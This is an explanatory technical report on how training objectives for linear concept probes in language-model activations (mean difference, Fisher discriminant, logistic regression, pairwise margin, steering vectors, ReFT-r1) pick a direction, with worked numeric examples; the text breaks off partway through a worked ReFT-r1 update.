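# Training objectives for linear concept probes in language-model activations

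## What is a linear concept probe, and what does its training objective decide?

A linear concept probe is a formula that scores how strongly a concept, such as French text or a mention of a bank, is present in a language model's internal state. It consists of one list of numbers, called a direction, which a researcher fits to examples. The training objective is the rule for fitting the direction. Different objectives applied to the same examples generally give different directions, which can differ in how well they pick out the concept in new text and in how the model's output changes when someone shifts its internal state along them.

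The method is about a decade old. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace its rise to a series of papers from 2015 to 2018. Researchers tested whether a classifier could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from the numbers inside a model. It often could, and by 2019 the field had catalogued a large amount of information present in models. It is harder to determine what follows from the presence of information, and the survey still treats that question as needing care.

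### Activations and scores

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, typically a few thousand in models of moderate size. At the start, this vector encodes only the token's identity and position. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part draws on the vectors of the current token and the tokens before it, while the feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately.

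The attention and feed-forward parts of a layer each add their result to the vector that is already there. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a practical survey, describes the layer as first computing x + attention(x), then adding the feed-forward part's output to that sum. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more step turns the vector into a number for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those numbers into probabilities for the next token (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). In this report, an activation is the vector for one token after a given layer.

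A concept detector is any function that turns activations into a score for how strongly a concept is present. A linear probe is one of the simplest detectors. It multiplies each number in the activation h by the matching number in the direction w and adds the results, which gives the dot product w · h.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and let w = (0.6, 0, 0.8). A token with activation (2, −1, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Another token, with activation (1, 4, −0.5), scores 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2. If we set the threshold at 1.9, halfway between the two scores, the detector flags the first token but not the second. Because w has length 1, the score is how far the activation extends along w. The second activation is longer than the first, but it scores lower because it is nearly perpendicular to w.

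One activation can score high along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a cat, which tends to score high on both a "furriness" direction and a "pointy-earedness" direction. On that account, a high furriness score means that the model, at that layer, represents the input as strongly involving furriness. Any direction yields a score, even one drawn at random, so saying that a direction's score tracks furriness is a further claim about the model.

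### The linear representation hypothesis

That further claim is the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form, which goes back to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, it holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods and do not test it.

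The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent all the features they use as directions. This looks false, since language models appear to represent the days of the week on a circle, for example, which a single direction cannot capture. The weak version is that networks represent some features as directions. It cannot be refuted, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature that was never among the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same.

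Lee and colleagues propose to tie each claim to a specific model, location in the model, feature and dataset. Their best example is a small GPT model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, reached 99% at the fourth layer. Only the description of the feature had changed. So a failed probe may mean that the researcher named the wrong concept, and a successful one is evidence about that concept at that layer, on that kind of data.

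### Why next-token pretraining might produce linear structure

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token, without specifying any concepts or directions. The model's last step probably explains much of why concepts still end up linearly readable. In that step, the model scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's vector. The difference in log-probability between any two candidate tokens is therefore a linear function of the final activation. If a concept shifts the odds between tokens in a regular way, the shift should show up along a direction.

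Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They imagine that hidden concepts with discrete values, such as topic or sentiment, generate the text. A model that predicts tokens well enough then has a final activation f(x) that satisfies, approximately,

f(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b,

where log p(c | x) lists the log-probability of every combination of concept values given the text x so far, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Three familiar findings follow. Two texts that differ in a single binary concept differ, roughly, along one direction. Adding that direction to an activation changes the implied probability of the concept. And a linear classifier can read the concept off.

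The result depends on four assumptions, which Liu and colleagues call mild. Training must make the model's predictions match the true probabilities. The token vectors must be varied enough to span the whole activation space. Changing the next token must not shift the probabilities of the concepts very much. Finally, the text and its next token together must nearly determine the concepts behind them. This last condition is the most likely to fail for concepts of meaning because, as they point out, a speaker's intent or tone may not show in the wording of a sentence. Their test on real models used 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one binary concept. In Llama-2 and Pythia models, the direction of each pair lined up with the weights of a classifier for the same concept and much less with the weights of the others. This fits the theory, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the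 directions and the classifiers came from the same pairs.

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, derives linear probes differently, from the old idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. He proves that accurate prediction places the vectors of such tokens close together. For example, many other place names could replace "Jordan" in the phrase "traveled to Jordan". Because their vectors lie close together, the combined evidence they give a place-name probe for "location" behaves roughly like a single direction. Wang's bound on the probe's error is the sum of four terms: the model's own prediction error, how loosely the tokens of a class cluster, how badly the evidence from plausible tokens matches the label, and the error from having a limited number of labelled examples. Because of the third term, the theorem offers little support for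 probing a concept that makes little difference to which tokens fit. The result also depends on nine assumptions, and Wang's own evidence for the theory is a simulation with 48 token types.

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) start with a table of which words ever follow which contexts. They argue that training implicitly breaks this table into its main patterns of variation, through singular value decomposition, and that these patterns are the concepts. With toy sentences about organisms, the first pattern separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. Their argument assumes that the vector for each context can take any value, regardless of the network's architecture, and that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Large language models are far from meeting the second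 condition, because they have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens and vectors with far fewer dimensions.

The theory survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a proof that, under certain conditions, models that assign the same probabilities to text either all have a given linear property or all lack it. If those conditions are realistic, linear structure depends more on what a model has learned to predict than on the particular training run.

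The derivations of Liu, Wang and Zhao concern the vector that feeds the final prediction, but researchers usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Theory gives some reason to expect a readable direction, but researchers still have to show by experiment that one exists in the layers they most often probe.

### Two losses, and two ways to fit a direction

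A loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and two losses are involved here. The pretraining loss measured how badly the language model predicted the next token over a vast body of text, and training adjusted all the model's weights to reduce it. The probe's loss is used later, when those weights are frozen and training adjusts only the direction w, which consists of a few thousand numbers at most. Choosing a probe's training objective means choosing this second loss. The two are easy to confuse because one kind of probe also uses next-token prediction as its loss, but even then the model's weights do not change.

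The first family of objectives trains the probe as a classifier. The researcher runs the model on texts with and without the concept, stores the activations, and finds a direction along which the positive examples score higher than the negative ones. Logistic regression does this, and subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one is a cruder way to do it. Training doesn't use the layers after the probe, so a direction can separate the examples well even if it has no effect on those layers.

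The second family trains the direction only through its effect on the model's predictions. The researcher adds the direction to the activations at some layer while the model processes a text that contains the concept, and measures the probability the model assigns to the text's tokens. Training then adjusts the direction to raise that probability. The simplest version uses no negative examples and does not train the direction to separate texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. The direction can still be used as a detector by taking its dot product with new activations. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares both families on the same detection and steering tests.

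A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns directions without concept labels. It is trained to reconstruct each activation using only a few of its many directions, which are called latents. Researchers attach descriptions to the latents after training, which makes SAEs a natural comparison for directions fitted to a named concept.

### What the examples label

The kind of concept affects what a good detector has to do. A lexical concept, such as mentions of the word "bank", is marked by particular words or tokens. A semantic concept, such as financial risk, depends on meaning and can appear without any fixed word. For example, a sentence about depositors queuing outside a lender is about financial risk, though it contains neither "financial" nor "risk". A sentence about a muddy river bank counts as a mention of "bank" but has nothing to do with finance.

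The labels also differ in whether they apply to single tokens or whole texts. A token-level label marks whether a token carries the concept, which is easy to decide for "bank". For financial risk, it is hard to tell which token carries the concept, and people more naturally label the whole text. But a linear probe scores tokens, so Wu and colleagues train their probes by copying each text's label onto all its tokens. Even "the" then counts as a positive example if the text around it does. At test time, they use the highest token score as the text's score.

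### Why the choice matters

Suppose the first of the two earlier activations, (2, −1, 3), has the concept and the second, (1, 4, −0.5), lacks it. The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) separates them, with scores of 3.6 and 0.2, and so does the direction (0, −0.6, 0.8), with scores of 3.0 and −2.8. However, the two directions disagree about a new token with activation (4, 3, 0). Its score on the first is 2.4, above the halfway threshold of 1.9, so the concept is detected. Its score on the second is −1.8, below the halfway threshold of 0.1, so the concept is not detected. The two labelled examples aren't enough to determine which result is right. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and training sets are often small (Wu and colleagues use 144 texts per concept in their main experiments), so there is usually a lot of room for such disagreement. The training objective determines which of the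 candidate directions the researcher gets.

The best direction depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to flag texts about financial risk needs a direction for reading, and cares only that the scores come out in the right order. Someone who wants the model to write about financial risk needs a direction for steering, which means altering activations to change the output. For someone who wants evidence about what the model represents, it also matters whether the model's later computation uses a feature, which Lee and colleagues distinguish from whether the feature is linearly decodable at some layer. A successful probe is evidence that the feature is decodable, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention on the model. Training through the model does build an effect on the output into the direction, but it doesn't guarantee a good detector, because a model may respond strongly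 to a push along a direction that ordinary text about the concept hardly activates.

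## How do classification objectives choose a direction?

Every classification objective uses stored activations h, each with a label y that is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The mean difference only subtracts one class average from the other. The Fisher discriminant, logistic regression and the pairwise margin start from the same subtraction, in a sense made exact below, and then correct it for how activations vary within each class. Whether the correction helps depends a good deal on how many examples are available to estimate it.

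### The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant

Let μ₁ be the average activation of the positive examples and μ₀ the average of the negative ones. The mean difference is

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀.

Difference-in-means takes one pass through the data and has no settings to tune. Wu and colleagues average the activations over every token of the positive texts, subtract the same average for the negative texts, and rescale the difference to length 1. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of new texts, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number.

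Among all directions of length 1, the mean difference puts the average scores of the two classes as far apart as possible. That is not quite what a detector needs. If scores also vary widely within each class, the classes overlap despite the large gap. The Fisher discriminant therefore maximises the gap relative to the spread,

(w · Δμ)² / (wᵀSw),

where S is the within-class covariance. This is a square table with one row and one column per dimension, and it records how much each dimension varies within a class and how strongly the dimensions vary together. The quantity wᵀSw is the variance of the scores within a class. The maximum lies at

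w = S⁻¹Δμ,

the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the covariance. As Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out, this is the best possible direction if both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance. No other score then has a higher AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative. Real activations meet that condition only roughly.

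### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have two dimensions. Negative examples have mean (0, 0) and positive examples have mean (1, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it gives an AUROC of 0.5.

For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the AUROC of a direction has a simple formula. Take the score of a random positive minus the score of a random negative. This difference has mean w · Δμ and variance 2wᵀSw, and the AUROC is the chance that it is above zero:

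AUROC = Φ(w · Δμ / √(2wᵀSw)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Along the mean difference (1, 0), the gap is 1 and the within-class variance is 1, so the AUROC is Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. The Fisher direction works out as (1, −0.8), up to a scale factor. Its gap is still 1, but its within-class variance is only 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8² = 0.36. The AUROC rises to Φ(1.18), or about 0.88.

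The gain comes from cancelling noise. For example, the first coordinate might rise with both financial risk and formality of writing, while the second rises only with formality. A formal text unrelated to financial risk might have the activation (1.5, 1.5), and a chatty text about financial risk might have (0.5, −0.7). The mean difference scores them 1.5 and 0.5, wrongly ranking the formal text higher. The Fisher direction corrects the order, scoring them 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 and 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06. Its negative weight on the second coordinate removes the part of the first coordinate's noise that is predictable from the second. At a correlation of 0.8, that part is 64% of the noise variance, so a fraction of 0.36 remains.

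### Filters and patterns

Financial risk has no effect on the second coordinate in the example, but reading the weights (1, −0.8) as a description of the concept would suggest a negative effect. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this confusion by using a distinction between filters and patterns from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues. A probe's weights are a filter, which extracts the concept from an activation. The corresponding pattern describes how activations change when the concept is present.

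The pattern of a filter w is Cw, where C is the covariance of all the examples, positive and negative together. In the example, with equal numbers of each, C has rows (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying C by the Fisher direction (1, −0.8) gives (0.61, 0), which points along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker show that the pattern of the Fisher direction always points along the mean difference.

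The angle between two directions is therefore a poor test of whether they concern the same concept. The filter and the pattern in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.78, and with thousands of correlated dimensions the similarity can be far lower. The distinction between filters and patterns is also a reason to doubt that the best direction for reading a concept is the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker found that directions nearer the mean difference were better for steering.

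### Logistic regression begins at the mean difference

The Fisher direction comes from a formula. Logistic regression reaches its direction by trial and correction. It turns the score z = w · h + b into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that the example is positive, where b is a constant called the intercept. The loss for one example is the binary cross-entropy,

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The loss on a positive example is 0.01 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, which moves w in small steps against the gradient. For this loss, the gradient is the average of (p − y)h over the examples.

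Start from w = 0 and b = 0. Every example then has p = 1/2, so each positive contributes −h/2 to the average and each negative contributes +h/2. If half the examples are positive, the gradient is

−½ × ½μ₁ + ½ × ½μ₀ = −¼Δμ,

and after one step of size η the direction is w = (η/4)Δμ. The first step of logistic regression is the mean difference.

This result is exact only when the classes are balanced. If 90% of the examples are negative, the first step also moves w away from the average activation of the negatives, which may have little to do with the concept. Starting the intercept at the log-odds of the class frequencies restores the mean difference, as does weighting each positive example by the number of negatives divided by the number of positives. Wu and colleagues train a probe with no intercept on equal numbers of positive and negative texts, but they treat each token as a separate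 example. If the positive responses are longer than the negative ones, the probe's first step differs slightly from the mean difference.

The later steps bring in the covariance. While scores are small, p is close to 1/2 + z/4. Shift the activations so that their overall average is zero, and with balanced classes each step becomes approximately

w ← w + (η/4)(Δμ − Cw).

Cw is zero at first, so the first step is along Δμ. In the two-dimensional example with η = 1, this step gives w = (0.25, 0). Because the coordinates are correlated, Cw is now (0.31, 0.2), and the second step takes w to about (0.42, −0.05), where the negative weight on the second coordinate begins to appear. The steps converge to Cw = Δμ, which again gives the Fisher direction.

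The approximation fails once scores grow large, but logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant still have the same direction if the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance and data is unlimited. On other data, their directions generally differ. An example that the probe already classifies correctly with high confidence has p − y near zero and barely moves w, so the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it increasingly determine the direction. The mean difference instead gives every example in a class the same weight.

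### When there are fewer examples than dimensions

Everything so far assumes enough data to estimate a covariance. With several thousand dimensions, S has millions of entries, and if there are fewer examples than dimensions it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker get around this by adding a constant c to its diagonal:

w = (S + cI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A very large c swamps the covariance and leaves the mean difference. As c shrinks, the correction grows. In the two-dimensional example, c = 1 gives the direction (1, −0.4) and an AUROC of about 0.84, between the two extremes. What counts as large varies enormously between models. The average within-class variance per dimension is about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B but between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so Sadeghi and Becker set c as a multiple of it.

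When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, some direction can nearly always separate the two classes perfectly, whatever the labels. Logistic regression then has no minimum loss to reach. Lengthening a weight vector w that points in such a direction makes every prediction more confident, so the loss keeps falling towards zero while the weights grow without limit. The direction of w approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the nearest examples of the two classes. Only the few examples at the edge of that gap determine this direction, so a few unusual texts can change it a lot.

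In practice, the classes can usually be separated perfectly. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for a linear classifier with zero training error at 28 layers on each of six datasets, and found one in 152 of the 168 combinations. They use an old remedy, an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. Because the penalty grows with the length of w, the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights.

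The penalty also changes the direction. At the minimum, λw equals the average of (y − p)h. If λ is very large, w is close to zero, so every p stays close to the overall share of positives and the average becomes proportional to Δμ. A strong penalty therefore gives the mean difference. RAPTOR first rescales each dimension to unit variance, so a strong penalty there gives the mean difference with each dimension divided by its variance. Stopping training early has a similar effect to a strong penalty, since the first step lies along the mean difference. As the penalty approaches zero, the direction approaches the maximum-margin direction if the classes are separable.

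RAPTOR chooses the logistic regression penalty λ separately for each model, layer and dataset. It fits probes with 100 values of λ, keeps the value with the highest validation accuracy, and refits on the training and validation data together. Gao and colleagues compared it with the mean difference and with logistic regression at a fixed penalty, λ = 1/n for n training examples. They probed the last token's activation in six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on datasets that included sentiment, hate speech and sarcasm. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 86.6% for RAPTOR, 83.6% for the fixed penalty and 82.7% for the mean difference. Logistic regression with a poorly chosen penalty can evidently do worse than the mean difference. On the Common dataset, the mean difference beat the fixed-penalty probe at the best layer in all six models, by 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points,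 while RAPTOR beat both.

The four-point lead over the mean difference probably overstates the difference between the directions, because accuracy also depends on the threshold. Logistic regression fits its own threshold, whereas Gao and colleagues set the one for the mean difference halfway between the class averages. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the two methods on medical question answering, with probes trained on textbook-style wording and tested on that and other registers. The mean AUROC was 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for the mean difference. This does not contradict RAPTOR, since the task is different and some of the test data had shifted away from the training data, but it shows that the covariance correction sometimes does not help.

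Gao and colleagues also measured how much a direction depends on the training texts. They dropped a random 20% of the data, refitted the probe, repeated this 20 times, and averaged the absolute cosine similarity between the resulting directions. The median over their 18 settings was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the fixed penalty, averaged over layers. The mean difference was more stable than either, as expected of an average.

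They explain this by splitting the fitted direction into a signal part of length α along the true direction and a noise part of length σ perpendicular to it. Two probes fitted to independent samples share the signal but have unrelated noise, so their cosine similarity is roughly α²/(α² + σ²). By this formula, a similarity of 0.90 means the noise part is one third as long as the signal part. The samples in the experiment overlapped heavily, so the noise is probably larger than that. The penalty controls the ratio of signal to noise. Some shrinkage suppresses noise, but too much also discards useful covariance information.

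### Training on pairs

Logistic regression grades each example on its own. The pairwise logistic margin takes a positive and a negative example together and looks only at the difference between their scores, m = z₊ − z₋. Its loss is

−log σ(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ),

averaged over pairs, where σ is the same function that turns scores into probabilities in logistic regression. The intercept cancels in the subtraction, so this objective learns a ranking and leaves the threshold for later.

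On a finite sample, AUROC is the share of positive–negative pairs with m above zero (ties count half). Gradient descent cannot raise that share directly, because a tiny change in w usually reorders no pairs, which makes the gradient zero. The pairwise loss is a substitute that changes smoothly with m. It is 2.13 for a pair in the wrong order by 2 points, 0.69 for a tie and 0.13 for a pair in the right order by 2 points.

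The loss also puts a lower bound on AUROC. Divided by log 2, it is at least 1 for every pair in the wrong order and above zero for every other pair, so its average over all pairs is at least 1 − AUROC. If the average loss before this division is 0.07, the AUROC on those examples is at least about 0.9. The loss keeps falling as the margin widens within pairs that are already in the right order, so a direction with a slightly lower loss can have a slightly lower AUROC.

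The same calculations suggest that using the pairwise loss should rarely matter much, even when a probe will be judged by AUROC. From w = 0, its first step over all pairs is again along Δμ, whatever the class balance. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, its minimum is again in the Fisher direction, S⁻¹Δμ. The two losses can lead to different directions only when the data don't fit this Gaussian model or are limited.

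The revised version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) supports this. The paper studies a model that runs its activations through the same layers four times, and uses probes to tell which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The first version found that a probe trained on single replies scored far below one trained on pairs, and concluded that preference is mostly a relation between replies. The revised version withdraws that conclusion. When both probes were trained on the same features, one on 32,000 pairs and the other on the 64,000 separate replies, the estimated gap on 8,000 new pairs was under two percentage points. On the last pass through the layers, where both did best, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. Both probes rank a pair by subtracting one w · h from another, so comparing their scores cannot show that preference is relational.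 The strength of the penalty also differed between the probes, which makes the small remaining gap hard to interpret.

The choice of pairs can matter more than the choice of loss. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained on matched pairs, each containing a chosen and a rejected reply to the same prompt. Training takes the difference between the two final-token activations and fits logistic regression to that difference with label 1 and to its negation with label 0. This is equivalent to using the pairwise margin. Subtracting matched replies removes much of what the prompt contributes to both, which makes the direction easier to find. But the loss is then a proxy for the share of prompts on which the probe ranks the two replies correctly. That share can be high even when the AUROC over replies to different prompts is mediocre, because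 scores may shift from prompt to prompt.

### The losses compared on formatting styles

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They wanted to stop a model from picking up heavy formatting during training on human preferences, so they needed detectors for five styles: bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. For each style they generated 1,680 prompts, each with one response in the style and one without it, and held back about a fifth for testing. They used simple text-matching rules to mark which tokens carried the style, so they had labels for both tokens and whole responses. They then fitted directions to activations from layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B.

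Both cross-entropy probes weight the positive examples to balance the classes. The token-supervised probe learns from one label per token, and the sequence-supervised probe learns from one label and one pooled score per response. For the pairwise probes, the positives and negatives were shuffled and paired, with the smaller group reused until every member of the larger group had a partner. All AUROC values below are for single tokens, and the averages are simple means across the five styles.

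| Objective | Bold | Emoji | Horizontal rule | Table | Em dash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Cross-entropy, sequence labels | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| Cross-entropy, token labels | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Pairwise margin | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.951 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
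| Pairwise margin, one other style among the negatives | 0.963 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.996 | 0.980 |

Emoji are so easy to detect that the objective makes no difference. On the other styles, the mean difference does clearly worse than cross-entropy with token labels. Part of that gap comes from the labels. The mean difference averages over all the tokens of each response, most of which are ordinary words even in a response with bold text, so it is fairer to compare it with the probe trained on sequence labels. That probe still scores 0.015 to 0.049 higher on the four harder styles, which suggests that adjusting for covariance helps when there is this much data.

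Moving from sequence labels to token labels helps most for tables, where the AUROC rises from 0.961 to 0.995. This is unsurprising because the test also scores individual tokens. The pairwise margin performs about as well as cross-entropy with sequence labels, so it shows no advantage on AUROC, the measure it approximates. This evidence is weak, however, because Bhalla and colleagues trained pairwise probes on both tokens and sequences without saying which these results describe, and they standardised the activations only for the pairwise probes.

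Probes with similar AUROC can perform very differently in practice. Bhalla and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are correct with the share of styled tokens that the probe catches. For bold text, F1 was 0.52 for the mean difference, 0.67 for cross-entropy with sequence labels and 0.85 with token labels. They chose each threshold on the test examples, so all these scores are somewhat inflated.

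Bhalla and colleagues used their linear probes to filter training data and found that removing tokens flagged by the probe for one style also reduced the other styles. They describe the probe as acting like a general "style probe". They used the pairwise version, which includes a second style among its negatives, but this was evidently too little to isolate the target. Most of the negatives were plain responses, and a direction for formatting in general separates bold text from plain text about as well as a direction for bold would. None of these losses penalises a direction for responding to something absent from its negative examples.

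## How can next-token loss train a concept detector?

Next-token loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of a text. Unlike a classification loss, it doesn't use a concept label for each example, and it has the same form whether the text is about financial risk or river banks. So it isn't obvious why the scores of a direction trained with this loss should track the concept.

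A supervised steering vector (SSV) is a single vector that the researcher adds to every activation. It can detect a concept only as a by-product of how later layers use the activations. Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1) also adds a vector, but the size of the addition depends on how strongly the text already scores along that vector. If the vector gives the wrong texts high scores, the model's predictions get worse, so the next-token loss can correct it.

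### The supervised steering vector

Take a prompt x and a response y₁, …, y_T that contains the concept. At one layer, the researcher replaces each activation hᵢ with hᵢ + w and lets the later layers run as usual. The loss is

L(w) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; h + w).

Training lowers this loss over a set of concept-bearing texts by changing only w.

Start from w = 0. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to hᵢ, which lists how fast the log-probability changes as each number in hᵢ changes. Since the same w goes into every activation, a small w changes the log-probability by about Σᵢ gᵢ · w. The first gradient step, of size η, is therefore

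w = η Σᵢ gᵢ,

with the sum running over all the training texts as well. Each gᵢ includes effects on predictions several tokens later, because attention carries information forward from token i.

The first step of logistic regression was proportional to Δμ, a difference between average activations. The SSV's first step contains only derivatives, not activations, and these depend on the layers after the intervention and on how likely each token already was. The loss doesn't compare positive texts with negative ones or reward w for pointing in the direction in which their activations differ.

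*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025), a follow-up to AxBench, proves the same result for a vector w multiplied by a fixed strength α. The gradient for w is then α times the gradient that reaches the layer's activations. This steering vector can move in any direction of the activation space. The paper contrasts this with training a bias vector inside the layer, where fixed matrices transform the gradient first and can confine the bias to certain directions.

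In practice, the first step only roughly follows the gradient. Wu, Yu and colleagues use the optimiser AdamW, which rescales each coordinate separately, so its first step mostly keeps the signs of the gradient and discards the relative sizes. Their best settings for next-token loss on Gemma-2-2B gave only 36 updates (6 passes through 72 texts in batches of 12). Later updates use gradients at the shifted activations h + w, so the final direction can differ from the initial one.

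### Why a push might also work as a detector

The gradient is easiest to interpret at the last layer, just before the dot products with the token vectors. Let e_v be the vector of candidate token v, and ignore a rescaling step that many models apply first. The gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token y is then

g = e_y − Σ_v p(v) e_v,

the vector of the token that came next minus the average token vector, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model already gave y a probability near 1, the difference is close to zero. The SSV therefore learns most from the tokens in concept-bearing text that the model didn't expect.

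Suppose activations have two dimensions and the vocabulary contains three tokens: "loan" with vector (1, 0), "river" with vector (−1, 0) and "the" with vector (0, 0). The model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the next token in a financial text is "loan". The average token vector is (0, 0), so g = (1, 0). The SSV starts along the first coordinate, with no weight on the second, because the second coordinate doesn't affect the predictions.

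Now suppose that financial texts differ from other texts by (0.1, 3) on average, and that within each class the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. By the formula for Gaussian classes, the mean difference has an AUROC of about 0.98 and the SSV's initial direction about 0.53. A classification objective trains a probe to use the second coordinate, where the classes differ most. Next-token loss doesn't train the SSV to use that coordinate, because the later computation doesn't depend on it.

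There is also reason to think this can work in real models. To a first approximation, replacing an activation h with h′ changes the log-probability of the concept-bearing text by g · (h′ − h), so the later layers make this text more likely when the activation scores higher along g. If the model represents the concept along a direction, and later layers use that direction to predict words that go with the concept, then text about the concept should score high along g.

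This argument has two weak points. The approximation holds for small changes, but two activations from different texts can be far apart. The gradient also varies from token to token, and a single w has to represent all the gradients. If they point in very different directions, their sum may not represent any of them well.

Next-token loss can also reward a push one token before the detector should score high. In "The bank raised its rates", a push at "The" can make "bank" more likely, but the model hasn't seen "bank" yet, so the activation can't reveal that it comes next. A detector for mentions of banks should score high at "bank", where a push affects the loss only through later words such as "rates". So the SSV learns what helps predict the concept, which may differ from what records that the concept has just appeared. This timing mismatch should matter less when a concept runs through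 a whole text.

Finally, the SSV learns whatever makes the training texts more likely, whether or not it relates to the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the concept-bearing responses and trained the vectors in Gemma models. Gemma presumably failed to predict some of GPT-4o-mini's style. With only positive texts, the loss rewards imitating that style as much as introducing the concept.

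### ReFT-r1 makes the push depend on the score

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 with AxBench as a method for both detection and steering. It uses one direction w of length 1. The score of token i is

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let s be the mean of the k highest scores in the text. ReFT-r1 then changes every activation to

hᵢ + s w.

The same vector w thus determines both the score and the direction of the push. A text that already scores high gets a large push, and a text whose scores are all zero gets none.

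The loss has two parts:

L(w) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; h + s w) + λ Σ aᵢ (over tokens outside the top k).

The added part is an L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the scores. It lowers the scores of all tokens except the k highest, which favours a detector that responds to a few tokens in each text.

To see what training does, it helps to pretend at first that the detector and the push use separate vectors. Let r be the vector that reads the score and w the vector that writes the push. Let g now be the sum of the gradients over all tokens in the text, taken at the pushed activations. The push is s w, so changing w raises the log-probability at the rate

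s g (the writing term).

Changing r affects the log-probability only through s. Let h̄ be the average of the k top-scoring activations, assuming all their scores are above zero. A small change in r changes s by h̄ times that change, and an increase in s changes the log-probability at the rate g · w. The gradient for r is therefore

(g · w) h̄ (the reading term).

ReFT-r1 uses one vector for both jobs, so the two terms add up. Together with the L1 penalty, one gradient step is

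w ← w + η [ s g + (g · w) h̄ − λ Σ hᵢ ],

where the last sum covers tokens outside the top k with positive scores. Training then rescales w to length 1. The derivation works because the hᵢ come from before the push, so they don't depend on w.

The writing term is the SSV's gradient multiplied by the score, and it makes w a better push. The reading term is new. It moves w towards the activations that scored highest when a slightly larger push would make the text more likely (g · w > 0), and away from them when a larger push would make the text less likely (g · w < 0).

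This resembles the term (y − p)h in logistic regression's gradient step, where the label y determines the sign. In ReFT-r1, the sign of g · w takes the place of the label, and it depends on whether the push improves the model's predictions.

### A worked update

Let w = (1, 0) and k = 2, and let a text's four tokens have activations (2, 1), (1, 3), (0.5, −1) and (−1, 0). Their scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. The mean of the top two is s = 1.5, so every activation moves by (1.5, 0). The average of the two top-scoring activations is h̄ = (1.5, 2).

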